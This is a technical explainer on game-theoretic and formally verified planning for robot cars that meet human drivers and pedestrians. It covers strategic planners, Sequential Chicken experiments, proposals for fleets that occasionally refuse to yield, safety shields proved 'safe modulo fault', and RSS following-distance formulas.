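The strategic planner models the human as a *noisily rational driver*, who is more likely to choose better actions but doesn't always choose the best one. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is its long-term value to the human and β is how reliably the human picks well. If braking is worth 3 more than carrying on, the human brakes 95% of the time when β is 1, but only 71% of the time when β is 0.3. Fisac and colleagues found that their robot overtook the human when β was 1 and stayed behind when β was below 0.3. A designer who trusts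 drivers less can therefore make the car more cautious by lowering β.

The robot attempted three simulated manoeuvres on a two-lane highway with each planner. With the tactical planner alone, it merged slowly when it started ahead of the human. When it started behind in the other lane, it got past but did not merge, and when it started behind in the same lane, it gave up overtaking. With the strategic value added, it completed all three manoeuvres. In the overtaking test, a version that also modelled the human's lane changes first drove up close behind the human to give them a reason to move over, then went round when they did not. The robot was this pushy partly because its reward included a preference for being ahead of the human.

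Fisac and colleagues gave the tactical planner a two-second horizon and several different starting plans, but it still failed to overtake. When the human held a slow, steady speed, the robot had to brake abruptly, because at every step it expected the human to accelerate out of its way. In their main tests, they left out the term for the robot's influence on the human's response. When they restored it, the robot in the harder merge cut in before it had passed the human, and the cars collided. More computing power does not remove the danger when a robot is certain that others will make room and they don't.

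These results come from a handful of simulated encounters. The simulated human accurately predicted the robot's next half second, so the simulations built in the premise that the human sees what the robot is doing. Stefansson and colleagues later used the same kind of two-level game in a driving simulator, where a person drove beside a platoon of four trucks. The trucks opened a wider gap when the driver had to escape an oncoming car and otherwise discouraged the driver from cutting in.

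No single method has replaced these two planners. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, proposed that the robot count the human's reward alongside its own, weighted by a selfishness factor, and tested six settings of that factor with 21 people. For crowded roads, Liu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Game-Based Multi-Agent Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed a planner that selects a few of the surrounding road users as players, and tested it only in simulation. This needs less computation than a game with everyone and causes less unnecessary waiting than a separate game with each. Other researchers try to infer whether a particular human is leading or following instead of assuming it.

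The 2016 method is still used for comparison. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) applies it to repeated encounters in which the robot is rewarded for slowing the human down. The paper criticises the method's fixed model of the human, in which a driver who slows for a merging car will do so every time. Real drivers learn how the robot behaves and may learn that it always gives way.

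### When people know that the robot will stop

The argument for going first works just as well from the human's side. The robot prioritizes avoiding a collision. Its sensors cover every direction, so it detects that the human has committed. It also reacts faster than a person and can brake later. If the human keeps coming, the robot should yield. The premises about the other driver are more reliable when that driver is a robot than when it is a human, and a human who won't back down makes the remaining premise true.

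In ordinary traffic, people who push in take a risk, because the other driver may be looking elsewhere or may refuse to give way. A robot that always watches and always gives way removes that risk. Templeton, a writer on automated driving, predicts in *How's how robocars might drive in the most chaotic of cities* (2019) that drivers will squeeze in front of robot cars in ways they would never try with a human. The danger is greatest for a robot that is widely known to be cautious.

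### Sequential Chicken

*Sequential Chicken* is a model of such contests in which neither side can be sure that the other will give way. Two road users approach a point where their paths cross. The model divides each path into squares and time into turns. Each turn, both choose at the same moment to go SLOW, moving one square, or FAST, moving two. Neither can stop or steer around the other. If both are within the last two squares at the same time, the model counts a crash. It measures everything in seconds, so the crash penalty is the delay a person would accept to avoid a crash.

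The solution starts from the end. Suppose both players are three squares from the crossing point, and one turn lasts a second. If one goes FAST and the other SLOW, the first gets through and the second loses half a second. If both go FAST, they crash. If both go SLOW, they are still level and too close to avoid a crash on the next turn. Let C be the crash penalty and p the probability that the other player goes SLOW. Going FAST costs C(1 − p) on average, and going SLOW costs Cp + 0.5. A player is willing to choose at random when these are equal, so

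p = 1/2 − 1/(4C).

With a penalty of 100 seconds, each player yields 49.75% of the time. This is close to a coin toss, because at this distance all that matters is doing the opposite of what the other player does.

Farther back, the same calculation uses the values already found. If both go FAST from a distance, they enter a closer and more dangerous game instead of crashing, so the value of that game replaces the crash penalty. Going FAST risks little at long range, so both usually do it, and each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer. The contest ends once one yields and the other does not, and most encounters end this way well before the last squares.

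This is the mixed-strategy equilibrium of Chicken, spread over many turns. Each player must keep some chance of not yielding, however small, so a robot that gave absolute priority to avoiding a collision could not play it. A vehicle controlled this way deliberately accepts a tiny risk of a collision, because without that risk the pedestrian would have no reason to give way.

Soni and Fox had their slow vehicle play this version of Chicken against the 27 volunteers. Every half second, the software predicted where the two paths would meet. If the vehicle and pedestrian would arrive there at about the same time, it chose FAST or SLOW at random, with the probabilities from the solution for a crash penalty of 100 seconds. SLOW halved the vehicle's speed. To keep the contests close, the experimenter started the vehicle nearer after each crossing the pedestrian won and farther away after each one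 the pedestrian lost.

Of 5,773 recorded moments, 572 were real contests in this sense. Pedestrians went first in 57% of them and the vehicle in 43%. As the model predicts, the chance that a pedestrian had yielded rose along an S-shaped curve, from about zero at 4 metres from the crossing point to almost certain close to it. The model fit best when pedestrians had a crash penalty of only 3 seconds, which means they would accept a one-in-six chance of a crash to save half a second. Soni and Fox would expect the penalty in real traffic to be something like millions of seconds.

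They offer several reasons for the low figure. Safety rules limited the vehicle to 0.2 metres per second, and the volunteers had to walk at less than a third of their normal pace, so a touch was unlikely to hurt anyone. The volunteers also knew that a passenger could cut the power. The model counts two road users in adjacent squares as a crash, so the 3 seconds may partly reflect the discomfort of having a vehicle come too close. If that is the reason, a robot might be able to deter people from pushing in by briefly invading their personal space, without any real risk of contact. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

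The fit has other weak points. Within a metre of the crossing point, the model predicts that pedestrians yield about half the time, but nearly all of them yielded. The model leaves out the option to stop, which real pedestrians have. Soni and Fox also fitted the data as if both sides had the same crash penalty and played optimally, although the vehicle used a penalty of 100 seconds. They did not test rival models, so a simpler one, such as people slowing down more as a vehicle gets closer, might fit equally well.

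### Should an empty car ever refuse to yield?

Templeton proposes that an empty robot car with the right of way should, very rarely, decline to make room for a driver who cuts in. It would still brake enough to prevent a serious impact, but would allow a small dent. It would do this only when there was very little doubt that the law was on its side and that the damage would be minor. Its recordings would show who was at fault, and the other driver would face a ticket, a delay and an insurance claim. Templeton thinks that if drivers expected this one time in a hundred, they would stop cutting in, and such collisions would hardly ever happen.

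The payoffs support him, provided that drivers know about the threat. Suppose the robot refuses to yield with probability q, the driver loses C units in a minor contact, and pushing in gains the driver 6 units when the robot yields. The driver then does better to hold back when Cq is more than 6(1 − q), the same equation as in the Chicken table's random equilibrium. If the robot refuses one time in a hundred, C has to be more than 594, which is 99 times the gain from pushing in. If that gain is worth six seconds, the contact has to be as bad for the driver as losing about ten minutes, and even a small dent is far worse than that.

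He adds a memory shared by the whole fleet. Human drivers who cut others off rarely meet the same person twice, but a fleet could recognise their cars and yield to them less often. This is tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating by default but refusing to cooperate with those who have refused.

A commenter on the article, FKA, objects that deliberately causing an avoidable crash is illegal, and that wanting to improve driving in general would not be a defence. FKA also raises the cases of people who cut in by mistake and innocent passengers in the other car. Templeton replies that human drivers in the same position get the benefit of the doubt because nobody can prove that they could have stopped, whereas a robot's logs will provide that proof. He regards the law as unsettled and thinks that societies might choose to change it. But he grants that the robot may not be able to see children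 in the other car. If it cannot tell who is inside, it cannot be sure that even a gentle impact is harmless.

Templeton's second proposal relies on prosecution instead of contact. Passengers could press a button to save the video when someone takes their right of way, and the company could give prosecutors the evidence against the worst repeat offenders. In the game, a fine has the same effect as a dent because it lowers the payoff for pushing in, so the robot can go on avoiding every collision. In the comments, he calls this preferable to allowing contact and says it has to be the answer for pedestrians.

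### Letting the aggressive driver go first

By contrast, *GamePlan* (Chandra and Manocha, 2021) gives impatient drivers priority at roundabouts, merges and junctions without signals. Software watches each vehicle for five seconds and scores its driver's aggressiveness from signs such as speeding, overtaking and weaving. The scores serve as bids in an auction for places in the queue, so the most aggressive driver goes first and the least aggressive last. The reasoning is that collisions happen when two drivers both insist on going, and impatient drivers are the most likely to go out of turn.

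The auction works like the ones search engines use to sell advertising space, with a payment designed so that drivers gain nothing by exaggerating their impatience. Suppose that going first is worth 0.25 per unit of impatience and going second 0.125, and that two drivers have impatience levels of 3 and 1. The winner pays the loser's bid times the difference between the two places, and neither driver gains by bidding dishonestly. If both bid honestly, the impatient driver wins and gets 3 × 0.25 − 1 × 0.125 = 0.625, which is better than the 0.375 from going second. If the patient driver bids high enough to win, they get 0.25 − 3 × 0.125 = −0.125, which is worse than the 0.125 from going second.

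The winner of an advertising auction pays money, but Chandra and Manocha interpret a driver's payment as the risk of going early, which nobody collects. If robot cars reliably let aggressive drivers through, most of that risk disappears. The patient driver in the example can then get 0.25 instead of 0.125 by driving more aggressively for five seconds. The ordering may well prevent collisions among drivers whose styles are fixed, but it gives patient drivers a reason to become more aggressive.

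Chandra and Manocha report that their method led to at least 10 to 20% fewer collisions and deadlocks on average than methods based on machine learning or other kinds of game, and did about 3.5% better than the best auctions that use money. They also demonstrated it in two real merges with human drivers. The method assumes that vehicles cross one at a time and that everyone accepts the order, so a human driver who never learns the order can still go out of turn.

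Commercial robot cars face the same choice between insisting on going first and giving way. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, moved in 2025 towards what it called "confidently assertive" driving. Engineers can make a car more assertive with hand-written rules or by training it on human driving, so this change does not show that Waymo uses any of the models described here. Templeton had argued in 2019 that a timid driver cannot operate in some cities. The commenter FKA noted at the time that Waymo had already learned to have its cars edge out at four-way stops, which claims their turn without forcing a crash. FKA also accepted that a car that relies on others to yield will sometimes hit one that doesn't, and gave an earlier collision between a Waymo car and a bus as an example.

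## A guarantee that holds if the human brakes when necessary

A robot car that edges out at a junction relies on the approaching driver to brake. Inala and colleagues devised a way for the robot to check each move in advance and proved that no collision will occur as long as the driver brakes when necessary.

A *safety filter*, or shield, sits between the planner, which decides where the car should go, and the controls. The planner can be any program, even one that ignores other traffic. Before the car carries out an action, the shield checks whether both vehicles could still stop without touching. If it can't show that they could, it replaces the action with a *backup action*, a simple evasive manoeuvre such as gradual braking in lane.

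Inala and colleagues call the resulting property *safety modulo fault*. The robot never collides with a human who satisfies the stated assumptions, but the proof does not cover other humans. In the notation of the first section, Π is the set of all human policies that satisfy those assumptions. The name refers to fault because the assumptions are meant to describe responsible driving, so if a collision happens anyway, the human is at fault.

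### The driver in the theorem

Time passes in short steps, and in each step the robot acts first and the human second. The human considers a sequence of actions u_H and scores it by

the minimum, over every u_R in Û_R, of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Û_R contains the sequences of robot actions that the human anticipates. The human's reward at step t is r_t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The human scores each plan by its worst outcome and picks the plan with the highest score, which is called a *maximin* objective. The human carries out only the first action and then plans again.

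Inala and colleagues add three assumptions:

1. Every unsafe state has a reward of minus infinity for the human.
2. The human anticipates the robot's backup action, so Û_R includes the possibility that the robot gradually brakes to a stop.
3. A human who cannot guarantee safety takes some action from a backup set, which the designers specify beforehand. The set might contain every way of braking at 3 metres per second squared or harder, with any steering.

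The objective describes a perfect planner, but the proof only requires the driver's plan to be safe against everything they anticipate. In the formula, any plan with a value above minus infinity qualifies, because a single unsafe state makes the whole sum minus infinity. A driver who brakes far too early or takes the slower of two safe routes still satisfies the assumption.

The robot therefore doesn't need to know what else the human wants. Sadigh and colleagues' planner could predict the wrong response if the reward weights it learned were wrong. The shield doesn't use the human's rewards, so it treats a driver rushing to hospital the same as one looking for a parking space.

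The guarantee depends on the backup set and on what the human anticipates, but designers can err safely on both. The proof still holds if the human anticipates more than the designers assume, or if the backup set contains actions that no driver would take. In the second case, the shield guards against more than it has to, which slows the robot. The harmful mistakes are choosing a robot backup action that surprises people and leaving out of the backup set something that drivers do in an emergency.

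The assumption about a human who cannot guarantee safety is needed because a rational driver in that position might not brake. Suppose a nervous driver anticipates that the robot could do almost anything, including darting out at the last moment. No plan is safe against all of that, and since every unsafe plan scores minus infinity, the driver has no reason to prefer braking. Inala, Ma and colleagues, in *Safe Human-Interactive Control Modulo Fault*, an undated variant of the paper, assume only that the human *considers* some action in the backup set, so the nervous driver still might not brake. Assuming that the driver actually takes such an action solves this problem.

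### How the shield checks a move

The shield extends model predictive shielding, an older method for robots controlled by learned software. Such software often performs well but has no safety guarantee, so designers pair it with a simple backup controller. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) uses a driving robot as its example. A state is *recoverable* if the robot can safely brake to a stop from it. The robot follows the learned software only if the next state would also be recoverable. Otherwise it brakes, which is safe because its current state is recoverable.

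This is enough when the obstacle is a wall, but a human driver may run into the robot after it has stopped. Inala and colleagues therefore define a state as recoverable if both vehicles come safely to rest within a set number of steps when the robot keeps taking its backup action and the human takes *any* sequence of actions from the backup set.

In each step, the shield goes through the following procedure:

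1. It calculates the state that the planner's proposed action would produce.
2. It calculates a region that contains every state the vehicles could reach from there if both took only backup actions.
3. It checks that the region contains no collision and that both vehicles are at rest at the end.
4. If the check passes, the robot carries out the planner's action. If not, it takes its backup action.

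The region is an over-approximation, meaning that it includes every state the vehicles can reach and may include some they cannot. Suppose the human is travelling at 15 metres per second and the backup set contains decelerations from 3 to 6 metres per second squared. If the human brakes at a constant rate within that range, after one second they have covered between 12 and 13.5 metres and are travelling at 9 to 12 metres per second. Over many steps, with steering as well, the exact set of reachable states becomes too complicated to calculate, so the shield uses a simple shape that encloses it.

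In this example the shape could be a box that combines every distance from 12 to 13.5 metres with every speed from 9 to 12 metres per second. The box includes a car that has covered only 12 metres but is still doing 12 metres per second. Steady braking cannot produce this, because a driver who has covered 12 metres has already slowed to 9 metres per second. The shield guards against that car anyway, so a pass can be trusted but a failure may be a false alarm. Computer scientists call this technique abstract interpretation and also use it to prove that programs are free of certain errors.

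### Why no collision follows

The proof shows that every time the human is about to act, either the state is recoverable or the human has a plan that is safe against everything they anticipate.

Both vehicles start at rest. The robot either makes a move that has passed the check or takes its backup action and stays where it is. Either way, the state is recoverable, so the condition holds.

Now suppose it holds at some later step. If the human has a safe plan, they take the first action of one, and no collision occurs. If they have none, the state must be recoverable, so the action they take from the backup set doesn't cause a collision either. There are two cases for the robot's turn.

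- *The planner's action passes the check.* The next state is recoverable, because that is what the check establishes, and the condition holds again.
- *The planner's action fails the check, and the robot takes its backup action.* If the human was following a safe plan, the plan already allowed for this action, because the human anticipated it. The rest of the plan is still safe. If the human had just taken a backup action from a recoverable state, both vehicles are now one step further along a course that ends with both safely at rest. Either way, the condition holds again.

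The same argument applies at the next step and at every step after that, so the vehicles never collide.

The proof allows for drivers whose intentions the robot misjudges. Suppose a driver approaches too fast to stop before the junction but intends to steer round the robot. The shield checks only the backup set, finds that the driver's braking would not be enough, and makes the robot brake. The plan to steer round still works, but only because the driver had allowed for the robot braking. The theorem does not cover a driver who expected the robot to keep moving and aimed for the space it was about to leave.

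### The check at the junction

In the crossing example, suppose the robot is waiting so close to the human's lane that any movement would put it in the way. Before the robot pulls out, the shield has to check what would happen if the robot then braked and stopped in the junction.

The human is 50 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second. If the backup set contains braking at 3 metres per second squared or harder, the gentlest braking in the set gives the longest stopping distance:

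15² / (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres.

The human stops 12.5 metres short of the robot, so the check passes and the robot may go.

This calculation assumes that the human brakes immediately. A driver who takes one second to react travels 15 metres before braking and needs 52.5 metres in total to stop. That driver hits the stationary robot, so the check should fail.

The theorem cannot represent a reaction time directly. Adding "hold your speed" to the backup set would not work, because the shield has to guard against every sequence of actions from the set, including holding the same speed all the way into the robot. The set doesn't record how long the driver has already waited. Designers can only account for the delay by assuming a gentler braking rate. A driver who brakes immediately at a metres per second squared needs 225/(2a) metres to stop, or about 52.5 metres when a is 2.14. If the designers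 put 2.14 in the set instead of 3, the check fails at 50 metres, as it should.

The immediate braking rate that can stand in for a delayed reaction depends on speed, though. A driver who is travelling at speed v, reacts after τ seconds and then brakes at b stops in the same distance as one who brakes immediately at bv/(v + 2bτ). The table uses a one-second delay and sets b to 3 metres per second squared.

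| Initial speed (m/s) | Real stopping distance (m) | Equivalent immediate braking (m/s²) | Stopping distance if the shield assumes 2.14 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.2 | 1.36 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 26.7 | 1.88 | 23.3 |
| 15 | 52.5 | 2.14 | 52.5 |
| 25 | 129.2 | 2.42 | 145.8 |

A shield set up for 15 metres per second would give drivers too little room in slow traffic and make the robot wait for needlessly large gaps on a fast road.

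The substitute also gets the timing wrong. After four seconds, the driver who reacted late has covered 46.5 metres, while the substitute, who braked immediately at 2.14 m/s², has covered 42.9. This matters if the robot is meant to clear the junction instead of stopping in it. With a gap of 45 metres, the shield would calculate that the robot gets out in time, but the real driver would arrive after 3.8 seconds, while the robot is still in the junction.

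Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, had already treated reaction time as a separate quantity. They proved several safety properties of ground robots using a computer program that checks mathematical proofs. One of these, *passive friendly safety*, requires that the robot can stop before a collision and leaves others enough room to avoid one. It assumes that other road users can brake at a rate of at least b and react within τ seconds. At speed V, they need a distance of V²/(2b) + τV to stop, which again gives 52.5 metres in the crossing example. The shield could probably treat reaction time separately too if its state description included a timer that started when the robot became committed.

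### Checking again, and braking in the wrong place

The shield repeats its check at every step, so the human's behaviour in the first moments can change the result. Suppose the robot starts a short distance from the human's lane. During its first second of movement, the check passes because the robot could still brake and stop before reaching the lane.

If the human keeps driving at 15 metres per second, they are 35 metres away after one second and would need 37.5 metres to stop. The robot's next move fails the check, so it brakes and stays out of the lane. If the human instead slows slightly, at 1 metre per second squared, they are 35.5 metres away after one second, travelling at 14 metres per second, and need only 32.7 metres to stop, so the robot may go. The robot doesn't have to work out whether the driver meant the slowing as a signal.

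Once the robot is in the lane, the same repeated check can make the human's task harder just when the human seems to be reacting slowly. Suppose the robot pulled out with the human 50 metres away, and the human then failed to slow for a second. The human is now 35 metres away and, at the assumed braking rate, needs 37.5 metres to stop. The check fails, so the shield triggers the backup action and the robot stops in the human's path. The human must now brake at 3.2 metres per second squared. If the robot had driven on and cleared the junction in its remaining three seconds, braking at 2.2 would have been enough.

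The fault lies in the chosen backup action, and the method lets designers choose another. Inala and colleagues tested a version with a no-stop zone in the junction. Inside the zone, the robot's backup action is to keep driving until it is clear, then brake. In the crossing example, this change prevents the crash that happens when the robot stops in the junction and the driver reacts slowly. A driver who brakes at 3 metres per second squared after a one-second delay covers 46.5 metres in the four seconds the robot needs to clear the junction, so the robot is gone before the driver reaches it.

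Driving on requires that the exit be clear and that the human treat continuing as one of the things the robot might do. The second requirement is a weaker version of the fourth premise in the argument for going first, which is that the human believes the robot will not back out.

Inala and colleagues also tried a backup action for motorways, where stopping in lane is dangerous. When a human joined from a slip road, the robot could pull over and stop at the edge of the road.

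### Tests with simulated and real drivers

Inala and colleagues tested the shield in simulation on three tasks. In the first, the robot and the human merged from two lanes into one. In the second, they approached an intersection from different directions. In the third, the robot had to turn left across the path of a human driving straight. The researchers chose situations in which both were trying to go first.

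They compared three controllers:

- an aggressive one, which drove towards its goal as fast as possible and ignored the human;
- the same aggressive controller with the shield added;
- a cautious planner, which the researchers designed by hand to avoid collisions without a shield.

The cautious planner used the cross-entropy method, which tries many random plans, keeps the best ones and searches near them for better ones. It scored each plan by its progress towards the goal, with a large penalty for a collision, and predicted that the human would keep moving at the same speed and in the same direction. As described in the first section, such predictions leave out how people make room, which helps explain why the planner was slow.

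For the shield, the robot's backup action was to brake without steering. The human's backup set consisted of braking at anywhere from half the robot's rate to the full rate while steering up to 18 degrees to either side.

The simulated humans followed the social force model, originally developed for pedestrians, in which a goal attracts each person while obstacles and other people repel them. Inala and colleagues averaged each result over 100 simulations. The aggressive controller was unsafe very often, and the cautious planner was still sometimes unsafe, though less often. The shielded controller was safe in every run, took only slightly longer than the unshielded one and was much faster than the cautious planner. The shield was also always safe with both alternative backup actions. The version with the no-stop zone never stopped in the intersection, but its journeys were slightly longer.

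This perfect record is weaker evidence than it seems. If 100 independent runs contain no collision, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The researchers had also tuned the shield to be as aggressive as possible while staying safe with these simulated humans, so the absence of collisions was partly a design requirement. And the simulated humans moved away from the robot automatically and could not overlook it.

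In a harder set of tests, eighteen volunteers controlled the human's car with a keyboard's arrow keys. The researchers asked them to put safety first but otherwise to drive aggressively and try to reach their goal before the robot. The unshielded controller was again the fastest and was often unsafe. The shielded controller was much faster than the cautious planner but, this time, somewhat less safe. Inala and colleagues describe it as almost as safe in the workshop version of the paper.

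### Why the unsafe runs do not refute the theorem

The theorem states that no collision occurs if the human satisfies the assumptions, so only a collision with a driver who satisfied all of them would refute it. If a volunteer collides with the robot, either the volunteer violated an assumption at that moment or the program failed to match the mathematics. The volunteer may have pressed the brake key a second late, braked at less than half the robot's rate, or tried to steer round a robot that they didn't expect to stop.

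The study shows how well the chosen assumptions fit people, and they did not perfectly fit these volunteers, who drove with keyboards. The volunteers were told to put safety first, so the mismatch may come more from their limited anticipation and ability than from their preferences. But a crash on a screen hurts nobody, and the researchers had encouraged them to compete, so some may have accepted risks that they would refuse on a road. A keyboard also gives much less control over braking than a pedal. The result can't be converted into a crash rate for real traffic.

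The cautious planner probably did better with people because it planned for them to keep going rather than brake. It therefore tended to stay out of the way of those who did keep going, but it took longer.

Inala and colleagues respond that designers could make the shield safer by choosing more conservative settings and tuning them to data from real drivers. In the crossing example, more conservative settings mean larger gaps. If the shield assumes that drivers brake at 3 metres per second squared, the robot may pull out in front of a car 37.5 metres away. If it assumes 2, the gap has to be 56 metres, and if it assumes 1.5, it has to be 75. Below about 1.3, the robot needs a larger gap than the 84 metres that would protect it from a driver who accelerates towards it at 3. The 84 metres allow the robot to clear the junction, while the shield prepares for it to stop there. But a designer who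 assumes very gentle braking and a robot that stops in the junction can end up with a more cautious robot than one designed to clear the junction ahead of an accelerating driver.

Tuning the backup set to recordings brings back part of the problem with learned models, because people may brake differently in a laboratory than on a street. The shield still has an advantage over a learned model, because its backup set has to be accurate only about emergencies rather than everything a driver might do. In the crossing example, only one number has to be right.

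That number also determines who counts as at fault. Suppose the designers assume that drivers brake at 8 metres per second squared, close to the limit for a car on a dry road. From 15 metres per second, a driver can then stop in about 14 metres. A robot that pulled out 15 metres in front of the driver would still be safe modulo fault, and any collision would by definition be the driver's fault, which few drivers would accept. The word "fault" has its everyday meaning only if the backup set describes what a reasonable driver can be relied on to do, and the mathematics cannot establish that. Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) instead assigns blame by specifying how the robot must behave.

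### Cars, sensors and starting points

The theorem covers one robot and one human. Inala and colleagues also ran simulations with several humans, but simulations cannot prove that the guarantee holds in those cases.

A third car can make the result misleading even if the human brakes exactly as assumed. Suppose another car follows the human at the same speed, 10 metres behind. When the robot pulls out, the human brakes at 3 metres per second squared, and the driver behind brakes equally hard but one second later. The gap shrinks by 1.5 metres during that second and then closes at 3 metres per second. The follower hits the human's car 3.8 seconds after the human starts braking, at a relative speed of about 11 kilometres per hour. The theorem still holds because the robot has touched nobody, even though its manoeuvre caused the crash.

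The human may see this coming in the mirror and brake more gently to protect the car behind. That is responsible, but it can take the human outside the backup set. To handle this case, the designers would have to include the third car in the state, give its driver a backup set, and check for collisions between the two human-driven cars. Each extra vehicle makes the region of possible states larger and the robot more likely to wait.

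The shield also needs the exact position and speed of both vehicles. In the crossing example, the check passed with 12.5 metres to spare. But if the human's true speed is 10% higher than measured and the true distance is 10% shorter, the human needs 45.4 metres to stop and has only 45. The calculation also omits any car hidden behind a parked lorry. Mitsch and colleagues included bounded sensor and control errors in their model and proved that the robot stays safe despite them. Designers could account for such errors in the shield by using a larger set of possible starting positions, though this would again mean more waiting.

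The theorem assumes that both vehicles start at rest, but in most road encounters at least one is already moving. The argument would work from any recoverable state, so in practice the guarantee depends on whether a car is far enough away when the robot first detects it. If a human comes round a bend at 15 metres per second and finds the robot in the junction 30 metres ahead, the state isn't recoverable with assumed braking of 3 metres per second squared, and the proof doesn't apply. To prevent this, the robot would have to treat every blind bend as if a car were about to appear.

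Ending at rest can also cause trouble. Mitsch and colleagues point out that a robot that only has to be stationary when somebody hits it may stop where others cannot avoid it. Their definition of passive friendly safety excludes this. Inala and colleagues' definition of a recoverable state does too, but only for the one modelled human, and not for a driver who arrives a minute later.

The guarantee does not require the robot to get anywhere, so a robot that never moves is safe modulo fault. Mitsch and colleagues add *liveness* proofs to their safety proofs, showing that a robot obeying the safety conditions can still reach waypoints and pass through intersections. The evidence that the shield lets the robot make progress comes from the simulations and the 18 volunteers.

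### Extensions of the method

Apparently nobody has repeated the user study, but researchers have developed other shields that relax some of the theorem's conditions.

A planner that ignores the human will keep heading into conflicts until the shield forces it to brake abruptly. *SHARP* makes the planner account for the shield. The robot estimates how likely the human is to do something that would trigger an emergency manoeuvre, and it adjusts its plan early if the expected penalty is high. In simulated driving with human trajectories from Waymo's recordings, *SHARP* performed better than a planner that used the same predictions but did not account for the shield. Recorded humans cannot respond to the robot, so this test doesn't show how people would react to the smoother driving.

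The shield also has to calculate how the vehicles will move, and a real car's behaviour on a wet road is uncertain. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) offers a guarantee that holds with high probability instead of certainty. The robot uses data to learn a statistical model of how it moves, which also estimates how uncertain its predictions are. A state counts as recoverable if the backup controller is sufficiently likely to bring the robot back to a region known to be safe. Designers could treat human braking the same way, by assuming that a driver brakes hard enough with a probability of, say, 99.9%, instead of assuming that every driver meets one minimum rate. They would then need reliable data on the rare drivers who don't brake hard enough.

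A shield can also track what a particular human is likely to be doing. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) describes one for a car that meets a person crossing its path. The person may be heading for any of several points along the edge of the road, and each destination has a set of movements that fit it. As the person moves, the car updates the probability of each destination and guards less against movements that fit only the unlikely ones. Ignoring what the car had learned about the person did not ensure safety in the tests. A filter that considered only positions and speeds was safe in 77.7% of runs and completed its task in 37.6%.

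Its guarantee still assumes that, at every moment, the car has given at least some minimum probability to a destination that fits what the person does next. The guarantee doesn't cover a person who suddenly turns towards a place the car had all but ruled out, much as the one that Inala and colleagues proved doesn't cover a driver who doesn't brake.

The filter could instead go in the human's car. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a filter for motor racing that prevents dangerous states while correcting a human driver's steering and pedal inputs as little as possible, and that needs no explicit model of the driver's intentions. If the approaching car at the junction had a reliable filter like this, the assumption that it brakes would depend less on whether its driver was attentive, but the robot would still have to identify which cars had one.

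## Rules that fix in advance what each driver must do

Designers can also prove a robot car safe by assuming that every other driver stays within stated limits, such as never braking harder than 8 metres per second squared, and responds to danger in a prescribed way. Whether drivers satisfy this assumption depends on what they do, whatever their motives, so a driver who panics and brakes at 9 metres per second squared violates it even if they want to avoid a crash.

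The best-known rules of this kind are Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed at Mobileye, a company that develops automated driving systems. They start from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. The law doesn't define "reasonable" in numbers. RSS does, for five rules:

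1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Leave others enough room when you cut in.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Prevent a crash whenever you can do it without creating a different one.

The shield in the previous section depends on a list of the evasive actions a human could take. RSS instead lists what each car, including the robot, may do.

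### The safe following distance

Under RSS, a robot following another car in a single lane is in a *dangerous* situation when the gap is smaller than a calculated safe distance. The robot must then make a *proper response*. After a limited response time, it must brake at no less than a set rate until the gap is safe again or it has stopped.

The safe distance has to be large enough for the robot to stop behind the leader even if the leader brakes as hard as the rules allow. Let v_r be the follower's speed and v_f the leader's. The follower has a response time ρ, during which it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the leader brakes at B at most. The safe distance is

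d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative.

For two cars at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), take a response time of 1 second, acceleration up to 2, follower braking of at least 4 and leader braking of at most 8 metres per second squared. The terms are then:

- **v_r ρ = 20 metres**, which the follower covers at its original speed before it brakes.
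- **½aρ² = 1 metre**, which it adds by accelerating during that second.
- **(v_r + aρ)²/(2b) = 60.5 metres**, which it needs to stop from its new speed of 22 metres per second.
- **v_f²/(2B) = 25 metres**, which the leader covers while stopping. The formula subtracts this because the leader's stopping point is that much further along the road.

The safe distance is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. With a response time of 2 seconds, it is 91 metres. The longer response time adds more than the 20 metres covered in an extra second, because the follower also accelerates for longer and then brakes from a higher speed.

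An example in Hasuo's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) uses the same three accelerations but a response time of 0.3 seconds, which is plausible only for a machine. The table shows how these choices affect the distance at 20 metres per second and how many 5-metre cars a lane could then carry per hour.

| Follower's response time | Leader's hardest braking | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
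| 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | 34.1 m | 1,840 |
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| 2 s | 8 m/s² | 91.0 m | 750 |
| 1 s | stops instantly | 81.5 m | 830 |

The last row covers cases such as a leader hitting a fallen tree. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption for everyday driving because followers would have to treat every car ahead as stationary. Assuming a higher limit on the leader's braking makes the proof apply to more real cases but slows traffic. A larger set of human policies creates the same trade-off.

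### Why the formula is enough

The formula compares only where the two cars stop, but a proof must also rule out a collision before then. Hasuo's proof does this by tracking the difference in speed. If the follower brakes less hard than the leader, then once it is faster, it stays faster until it stops. So the gap may grow at first, but once it starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until the follower stops. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when the follower stops, and the formula ensures that it is positive at both moments.

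This argument requires b to be smaller than B. Suppose an engineer sets b to 8 for a robot with excellent brakes and B to 4 for the leader. At 20 metres per second and a response time of 1 second, the formula gives a safe gap of 1.25 metres. But after 2.5 seconds the robot has covered 45 metres and the leader only 37.5, so the robot would already have hit it. The robot needs a gap of 7.5 metres, even though its total stopping distance is only 1.25 metres longer than the leader's.

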